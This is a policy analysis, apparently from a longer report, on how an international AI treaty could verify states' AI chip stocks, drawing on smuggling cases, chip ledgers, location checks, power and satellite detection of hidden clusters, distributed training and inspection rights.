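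The American nonprofit C4ADS searched public trade records of transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about 0.5% of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case, but C4ADS counted only shipments that named the chips.

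### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, obtained some of its supply from TSMC. CNAS counts these Ascend chips among the sources of China's computing power in 2024, alongside Ascend chips made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. TSMC alerted the American government to a possible breach of the export rules in October 2024, and by April 2025 it faced a potential fine of $1 billion or more.

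If inspectors had assumed that Chinese factories made all of Huawei's chips, their balance would have left out the dies from Taiwan. Even a perfect audit of SMIC would have missed those dies. Import records for finished AI chips might have missed them too, because a die becomes an AI chip only after packaging.

TSMC could say exactly how many dies it had made to a given design. But a contract manufacturer's records identify the customer that placed the order, which may not be the company that ends up with the dies. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the designs as well as the customers' names. The paperwork for Iraq's purchase of a fermenter had the same weakness, since it named the wrong user.

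### The missing chips in Malaysia

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, provides a small real example of a chip balance. Epoch cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The discrepancy is 50,000 chips, which Epoch converts to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

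The discrepancy does not show that the chips went to China. Some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch's model allows that none were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by Nvidia and American and Malaysian officials had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*.

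Malaysia's trade ministry has since said that its visits were routine and did not clear the company. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips but has required one to export them since July 2025. The country therefore had no import permit records to compare with exports. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to make a full inventory, and the US government put the company on a trade blacklist.

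Trade statistics show another discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison is useful because each government collected its figures without considering the other's. But a state that expected a treaty could make its import statistics less informative.

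### Errors in an imaginary balance

The example below is for a state that makes some of its own chips and buys most of the rest. The numbers are invented, but the 50% uncertainty for smuggling is modest compared with the uncertainty in published estimates.

| Term | H100-equivalents | Standard deviation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 200,000 | 20,000 | Share of working dies |
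| Legal imports | 800,000 | 16,000 | Double counting and wrong destinations |
| Smuggled imports | 150,000 | 75,000 | Undetected shipments |
| Exports | −50,000 | 5,000 | False or missing declarations |
| Verified destruction | −40,000 | 1,000 | Misidentified models |
| Expected stock | 1,060,000 | 79,000 | |

If the errors are independent, their squares add up. In thousands:

√(20² + 16² + 75² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 79

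Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise an alarm when the shortfall exceeded 1.64 standard deviations, or about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if the state hid twice that, about 260,000, which is a quarter of its stock.

If a state left 20,000 chips out of its declaration, the alarm would go off about 8% of the time, compared with 5% if it had hidden nothing. The loosest proposed treaties would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, and 79,000 H100s would be enough to exceed even that limit within a year. The balance would usually fail to detect an omission of that size too.

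Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. If inspectors knew the number of smuggled chips exactly, the standard deviation would fall to about 26,000 chips and the smallest omission they could reliably detect would fall to about 86,000. To detect an omission of 20,000, they would need a standard deviation of about 6,000, or 0.6% of the stock. To detect an omission of 79 chips, which could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, they would need a combined standard deviation of about 24 chips across all five terms.

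The calculation is also somewhat optimistic. If the same officials falsified several records, the errors would be in the same direction, and adding them directly would give a standard deviation of 117,000. Estimates of smuggling have a long upper tail, so a very large undeclared stock is more likely than the normal distribution implies.

### Exact counts and unreliable records

South Africa's uranium balance was imprecise mainly because nobody had measured the tails well. Inspectors can count AI chips exactly, so the declared side of a chip balance has almost no measurement error. All the uncertainty in the example comes from records that are missing, ambiguous or false.

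Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because a missing chip can have a serial number, a date of manufacture and a first buyer, which inspectors can investigate. Once an operator has mixed a kilogram of uranium with other uranium, inspectors can no longer identify it, so a material balance can show only that some amount is missing. For chips, inspectors could in principle replace the estimates in the table with a list of individual chips and reduce the error to nearly zero.

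False records are worse than random measurement errors because the state chooses them. Averaging repeated measurements usually reduces random error, but inspectors can't correct a false invoice by asking the same company for it again. They would need a second record from somebody with different interests, such as a supplier in another country.

### Serial-number ledgers

A ledger would list every chip by serial number and record each change of owner. Parts of such a ledger already exist. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a server system containing 72 banned Nvidia chips was at a data centre in Shanghai, and identified the chips by serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, which made the system, said it had matched the numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found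 in China to Malaysian customer*.

The manufacturer could use its records to identify the first buyer within days, but only after someone else had found the system. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It had relied on customers' written promises not to divert servers.

To find missing chips without a tip, someone would have to keep checking that each chip was still at the location recorded in the ledger. CNAS recommends requiring companies to notify the American government whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. This would keep the ledger up to date for companies that obey the rule. But a smuggler would stop reporting, so the ledger would still list the last lawful owner until an inspector visited.

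A treaty body would also need a ledger that covered many countries. Chips smuggled from Malaysia to China would first appear as missing in Malaysia's account, while China's own purchase records might look complete. If both countries were party to the treaty, inspectors could at least see from Malaysia's shortage that the chips were somewhere else.

### Random counts at declared sites

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip at a large data centre. If a site declares N chips, of which D are missing or fake, and inspectors check n at random, their chance of finding at least one is approximately:

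1 − (1 − D ÷ N)^n

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site were fake, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. For the same chance, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips if 100 were fake, and about a quarter of the chips if ten were. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and test that each one worked, to guard against replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

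Sampling declared chips mainly tests whether the declaration is correct. A chip left out of the declaration can't be in the sample, however many chips inspectors check. If a state honestly declares 980,000 chips and hides 20,000 in another city, every sample from the declared sites will match the declaration.

Inspectors could test completeness by drawing the sample from the suppliers' records instead. Suppose the suppliers have sold a state one million chips, and the state has hidden 20,000 of them. If inspectors picked 150 serial numbers at random from the sales ledger and asked to see those chips, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip. The balance in the earlier example could not reliably detect an omission 12 times as large.

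Honest owners lose track of chips too. Companies go bankrupt, throw away broken servers and sell old ones without good paperwork. If owners in an honest country could not account for 3% of their chips, finding a few untraceable chips would not show that a country was hiding any. Hiding another 2% would raise the share to 5%, and inspectors would need to trace about 1,000 chips to distinguish 5% from 3%. They would also need to know the honest rate, which nobody has measured.

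Nor can this method find chips that were never in the sales ledger, or that the ledger assigns to another country.

### On-chip location checks

Some chips can help prove where they are. The usual method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

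A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it cannot be in Shanghai. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that no other machine has, to show that the right chip replied.

Nvidia offers a free monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool collects data from the servers and uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

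TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, and that the company also plans physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. Even if each of 100,000 chips had the computing power of three H100s, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

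Location checks work best for owners who want to prove that they are complying, because a state with a secret cluster would disconnect it. Inspectors could still list every chip that had stopped responding and ask to see it. But chips also stop responding when they break, go into storage or run on a network isolated for security, so honest states would have many to explain. The list would also be useful only if the chips had been responding before the state decided to hide them.

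### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not make location tracking compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The industry has given different accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*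 (2026). Nvidia's November announcement supports his account, at least for its newer chips.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. By early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

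The choice between the two would affect how useful the act was to a treaty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March text, which would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as an alternative to a technical mechanism. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. The objection is fair, though the Commerce Department could make the audits unannounced.

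The March text would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, but not chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. An American declaration would therefore need a separate domestic registry, which China would presumably insist on.

### Why chips sold earlier are harder to account for

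Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace than new ones, which can be recorded in a ledger at the factory with a working key and a known buyer. A chip sold in 2023 may have changed hands several times, and its later owners had no duty to tell the manufacturer. Even companies that kept good invoices may have deleted them by the time a treaty takes effect.

Older chips also have weaker technical protection. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But it can cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine only for the two newer generations, so its reports on Hopper chips would be easier to fake.

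These older chips are a shrinking share of the world's stock. If the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the end of 2024 will make up only about 16% of it by the end of 2026. That is still about 8 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors failed to account for a quarter of 1% of them, they could miss an omission of 20,000, the size in the earlier example.

Governments should trace old chips while the companies that bought them still exist and their staff remember what happened. They could start with the largest orders, which account for much of the computing power and probably left the best records.

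### States that make their own chips

The strongest objection to a chip balance is that a government has power over every set of records when its own companies design, make and use the chips. It could order a factory to under-report its output and a data centre to omit the difference. Inspectors can check with a foreign seller only when the state buys its chips abroad.

China is the obvious case. Its production is still relatively small, and Epoch estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But if Nvidia's output were 15 million H100-equivalents, 4% would be 600,000, and a 10% error in that figure would be 60,000, three times the omission that would matter under a strict treaty.

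Foreign suppliers' sales records offer a partial check. As long as Huawei depends on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the amount memory makers have sold limits how many chips it can have made, after allowing for stockpiles and smuggling. Epoch thinks Huawei's share could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Foreign makers of chip-making machines also know what equipment they have sold to Chinese factories. Their records could establish the factories' maximum output, but not how much of it was AI chips, because the same machines can make phone processors.

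CNAS (2026) writes that adding capacity for AI chips and their main inputs takes years, so a new factory would be difficult to build quickly. It would be easier to cheat by understating the share of dies that worked at a declared factory. Resident inspectors could prevent this for new production by watching the wafers and counting the finished chips, but they could not count the dies from earlier years.

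For those years, inspectors would need something like South Africa's operating records, with logs for each batch of wafers that they could compare with purchases of materials and memory. A factory that makes millions of dies should produce many such logs, which would be hard to forge consistently. But a chip factory has no waste that it must keep, as a uranium enrichment plant must keep its tails, and it can destroy its defective dies. If the logs were gone too, inspectors could only use the factory's capacity to estimate the maximum number of chips it could have made.

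China could raise the same objection against the United States. Washington could pressure American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon to understate what they had sold or kept. Beijing could also doubt TSMC's records because Taiwan depends on American support, even if American officials saw them as independent. South Korean memory makers might be more acceptable to both sides, though South Korea is also an American ally. Each government would probably trust the balance most where it could compare several companies' records, and least where a single company designed the chips and kept them, as Google does with many of its TPUs.

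## Searching for undeclared AI clusters

A government can pressure every company that keeps records about its chips, so inspectors would also want to search for the chips themselves. A working cluster needs electricity, cooling, a building, technicians and money. Different people know about each of these, and the government may not control all of those people.

Most of this evidence comes from chips in use. Stored chips draw no power and give off no heat, and an ordinary warehouse could hold 20,000 H100s in 2,500 standard eight-chip servers. A search for working clusters can therefore reveal that a state is using undeclared chips, but it is a poor way to estimate how many the state has.

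### Electricity use by size of cluster

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW by themselves and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches, or 1.5 kW per chip for the whole site.

| H100s | Power | Ordinary loads of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | About 20 American homes |
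| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | A large hospital or a refrigerated warehouse |
| 20,000 | 30 MW | A paper mill or a medium-sized cryptocurrency mine |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | A large aluminium smelter or one of the biggest cryptocurrency mines |

An electricity company would notice a new 30 MW customer, but it could not tell from the size of the load whether the customer was training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW and reach 500 MW. Unlike offices, data centres use roughly as much power at night as during the day, but so do these mines and many factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The estimate is probably too low because it misses Chinese sites and some that companies run for themselves. Loads of around 100 kW, enough for about 70 H100s, are far more common.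 The United States alone has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

Foreign inspectors would also need access to the electricity records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Neither would help much with a site that generated its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such sites to become more common as American policy encourages data centres to supply their own electricity.

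More efficient chips will make power use a weaker clue. If new chips did the same computing with half the electricity, a 10 MW site could run twice as many H100-equivalents and look no different from outside.

### Cooling equipment and satellite images

Almost all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the cooling equipment the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings with up to about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a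 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW. Their evidence is a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at 1.5 kW per chip, 10 MW would power only about 6,700. On either figure, a building running 20,000 H100s would be large enough to detect.

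These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that satellites and other methods could not completely rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. False alarms would also be a problem. If a country had 50,000 large industrial buildings and a program wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 500 extra sites to check.

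Epoch AI has run the best public search so far. It looks for American data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local records, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has identified facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so the other 85% are mostly unmapped rather than hidden. A cluster that a government wanted to hide would be harder to find, because the government would not publish a building permit for it.

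Even known sites can be hard to confirm from images. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used high-resolution images to check the addresses of very large American data centres. Standard building designs made them easier to recognise, but images could be out of date, addresses could lead to the wrong building on a campus, and some new sites might not appear at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies. Inspectors could check a declared site this way, but both studies examined sites whose approximate locations were already known.

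Underground sites would be harder to see. Instruments that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors can help, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that these instruments have to be near the site. Inspectors could therefore use them to help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but not to search a whole country.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a 100,000-chip cluster under the sea. They found that heat sensors would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts would struggle to tell what was making the noise. Construction would be easier to detect. The cluster would need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, which only about 14 to 17 countries can build. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and commercial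 ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than sites that are underground or disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because large training runs need frequent repairs by hand.

### Builders, suppliers, staff and spending

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. The sizes for electricity and cooling come from published analysis, and the other sizes are rough judgements.

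| Evidence | Who might have it | Smallest useful size | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Grid operators | About 10 MW | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, other data centres |
| Heat and cooling equipment | Satellite and aircraft operators | About 10 MW | Factories, other data centres |
| Construction | Satellite operators, builders, planning offices | Sites that need new buildings or power lines | Warehouses, factories |
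| Network links | Telecom companies, intelligence agencies | No dependable size | Backups and ordinary cloud services |
| Equipment purchases | Makers of chillers, transformers and switches | Thousands of chips | Other data centres |
| Staff | Employees, recruiters, former colleagues | Any size, but better for large sites | Other secret or commercial computing work |
| Spending | Banks, auditors, budget officials | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Defence projects, ordinary investment |

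Network traffic is of limited use for finding undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that when a model trains in one place, most of the distinctive traffic stays inside the building. The site may need an outside connection only occasionally, for example to download data.

Large purchases of supporting equipment are harder to disguise as small ones. In one design that Teague and colleagues cite, a network for 8,192 chips needs 292 large switches. At the same ratio, 20,000 chips would need about 700. Switch makers could report such an order, but they would get similar orders from cloud companies every month. Inspectors would learn more by asking which customers had bought switches, transformers and chillers without declaring a data centre.

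The chips would cost far more than the electricity. At the draft agreement's 2025 price, 20,000 H100s would cost a state about $625 million. Running them for a year would take about 263,000 MWh, which costs $21 million at 8 cents per kWh. A democracy might struggle to keep the purchase out of its public accounts, but a secret defence budget could cover it. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes monitoring key points in the supply of AI infrastructure the way banks monitor for money laundering. The proposal is only a sketch, and banks themselves struggle with false alarms.

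### Power accounting at declared sites

A state might hide undeclared chips inside a declared data centre, where a large power supply and regular deliveries would not look unusual. Inspectors could meter every power line into the building and compare the readings with the declared equipment. If a site declared 20,000 H100s, inspectors would expect it to use about 30 MW at full load. A steady reading of 45 MW would suggest another 10,000 chips or other undeclared equipment.

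Small additions would be harder to detect. Five hundred extra chips would add 0.75 MW, or 2.5% of the total. Hot weather can raise the power needed for cooling by more than that, and busy chips use more power than idle ones. Inspectors could reduce the problem by metering the servers separately from the cooling, but counting the chips would usually be easier.

Researchers have mostly proposed power accounting to check what declared chips have been doing, rather than to find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which the operator reports all the work its chips have done. Inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust, then check that the reported work adds up to the total estimated from power-meter readings. Unexplained power use would suggest unreported work.

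The precision required depends on how much training the treaty allows. At the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier for an H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs:

(10^24 ÷ 4 × 10^14) seconds × 1.5 kW ≈ 1,040 MWh

A forbidden run under the stricter limit would use only 0.4% of what a 20,000-chip site uses in a year. If the yearly accounts had an uncertainty of 1%, the operator could do two such runs without creating a clear discrepancy. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would avoid this problem, because the whole site could not do that much computing in a year. Hourly readings would help enforce the stricter limit, since an operator that devoted all the site's chips to a secret run would have to explain about 35 hours of full power.

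Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell from power use alone what chips were doing if a government was trying to deceive them. They think it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn what honest work looked like. Baker and colleagues say that the sensors and secure enclosures still need to be designed and tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic estimate, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install the equipment.

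### Insiders and interviews

A large cluster needs people nearby. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Automatic systems can handle many faults, but Teague and colleagues point out that technicians still have to clean or replace network parts by hand. Electricians, guards, suppliers and AI researchers would also know something about the site.

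The chance that one of them reports it can be estimated roughly. If n people each have an independent probability p of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 100 people has a 1% chance per year of revealing a secret AI project, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the total falls to about 10%. Nobody knows the true probability for such a project, and people's decisions would not be independent, because a government would select loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Iraqi scientists, for example, kept quiet for years about dumping anthrax because they were afraid of Saddam Hussein.

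Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are one of the few methods governments could start quickly, because they need no new technology. They suggest keeping reports confidential and limited to violations of the agreement, so that employees would not have to reveal other secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, created in 2010, as a precedent. It also recommends international cooperation to protect people who report across borders. A Chinese or American engineer who reported a military project to a foreign inspectorate could otherwise be prosecuted for espionage.

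Interviews can reach people who would not come forward on their own. Inspectors could ask technicians separately when a building opened, what equipment it contained and where they had worked before, and compare the answers with each other and with the electricity records. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help one day but warn that governments could abuse them. Inspectors could more often use inconsistent answers to decide where to look next than to prove that a cluster existed, because honest people also forget dates. A well-prepared group could also give consistent but false answers.

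Inspectors could also track where leading AI researchers work. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include this measure. If several prominent researchers left public work at the same time, inspectors would have reason to ask questions, though the researchers might have joined a private company or a lawful defence project.

### Estimates of how much a state could hide

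The closest thing to a published model of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips together. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal (80% interval). The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal starts and carries out the plan competently, and that the United States carries out its own policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation.

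If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, that interval would be 50,000 to 700,000. The median in the same discussion is 1.5 million, presumably because the scenario's deal comes later, when there are many more chips. According to a reply, this median is "before accounting for detection". At 1.5 kW each, 1.5 million H100s would need about 2.2 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power, but a state probably still couldn't run that many in one place without being noticed. It could store most of them and run a small part.

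Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped with the scenario, reports that the group behind it expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The time estimate depends on the design of the Plan A deal, which lets lawful computing grow while restricting progress in algorithms, so a hidden project falls further behind.

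None of these figures is an estimate of how soon other governments would find a covert data centre. The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit is also loose. They subtract the chips whose owners are known or could probably be traced, which leaves about a million that could in principle be in one hidden cluster.

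How quickly inspectors need to find a cluster depends on what the treaty forbids. Twenty thousand H100s could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, so a search that took a month would be too late to prevent a violation. The same cluster would need about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of finding it each year, they would have about a 94% chance of finding it before then.

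### Training on scattered chips

Searching for large sites works only if forbidden training needs a large site. Chips that train a model together normally exchange enormous amounts of data, so developers keep them in one building. Newer methods let separate groups of chips do much of the work on their own and occasionally combine their results over slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. It cites Mueller, a critic who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require controlling distributed computing in general.

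Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, tested the objection by simulating what a well-funded developer could do in two years using ordinary internet connections and only groups of chips too small to require registration under the November 2025 draft. In the simulation, the developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP with two sites and about $1.6 million of hardware. It would need 34 sites and $31 million for 10^25 FLOP, and about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion for 10^26.

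Scattering the chips therefore becomes much less efficient as the run gets larger. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the amount of computing by 100 and the cost by more than 2,000. The largest model would also be only about as good as a well-designed model trained in one place with a fifth as much computing. These figures are extrapolations from smaller experiments, and the true costs could be higher. They could also be lower, because Rahman thinks his assumptions are mostly pessimistic about what such a developer could achieve.

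Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) replies that the draft's original definition of a cluster left a loophole, which MIRI closed by adding the limit on memory. According to MIRI, secretly training a frontier-scale model under this limit costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many sites. Each extra site needs equipment, electricity and visits from technicians, any of whom might report it. Inspectors who found one site might also find links to the others.

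This is a good reply for very large runs. MIRI describes tens of thousands of sites, which a government would find very difficult to keep secret. Even Rahman's 4,700 sites would contain about 75,000 H100s, which might leave a noticeable gap between declared chips and sales records.

The reply is much weaker at the draft's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman's two sites, at 24 kW each, would together use about as much power as 40 homes, so no satellite or electricity company could pick them out. They would also comply with the memory limit. A few people could run them, which makes a leak unlikely. Rahman adds that inspectors who found one of the sites might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation. The draft would forbid linking the sites to do this training, but inspectors would have little chance of noticing it unless they had already traced the chips.

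Unusual traffic between data centres would not prove cheating either, because companies have lawful reasons to train across several sites, such as limits on local power supplies.

### Access to suspected sites

Suspicions raised by satellite images or an insider are of limited use if inspectors cannot enter the building. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another party suspects. Two of the eight, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre, include no method of detecting hidden clusters.

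Inspectors who got inside would usually know quickly whether 20,000 chips were there. If the operator had already removed them, the evidence would be weaker than at a nuclear plant, because chips leave no radioactive traces on the walls. The power supply and cooling equipment would take longer to remove, and their size would indicate how large a cluster the building could have run. North Korea's refusal of a special inspection led to months of argument, which would be long enough to empty a data centre. A treaty would therefore need to give inspectors access within days and let them watch the exits while they waited.

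Inspectors would also need the right to see electricity records, interview staff without officials in the room, and act on intelligence from member states. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also recommends a promise not to interfere with satellites and other remote sensors, as in the START nuclear arms treaties. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusing inspectors a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding something. Making refusal a violation is sensible because inspectors can prove that it happened. Presuming concealment is riskier, since Iraq obstructed inspectors for years and turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons.

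A government might have good reasons to keep foreigners out of a military or intelligence site. Inspectors could still rule out a large cluster in some buildings by measuring the capacity of the power lines, generators and cooling equipment from outside the secure rooms. For example, a building that could draw at most 500 kW could not run more than about 330 H100s. This would rule out a 20,000-chip cluster, but not a few dozen chips or a room full of stored ones.

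A military computing centre with a 30 MW supply would need a closer inspection. The operator could turn off screens, cover unrelated equipment and remove documents. Inspectors could then choose servers at random and check whether they contained AI chips, without learning what programs they ran. The government might still object that the number and type of chips were secret. But if the chips counted as AI chips, the government should have declared them, and the inspectors would be confirming an omission.

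Governments might also limit the number of visits. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that could contain a large cluster and one of them does. If inspectors can visit ten a year and choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding it in the first year. If satellite images, electricity records and informants narrow the possible buildings to 20, the chance rises to 50%.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar quota when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both governments considered a fixed number of inspections. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes their preferred numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each could accept, rather than technical findings. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number,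 and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. If governments could not agree on access to military data centres, they might exclude those from an AI treaty, and a state could then omit them from its declaration without breaking the treaty.
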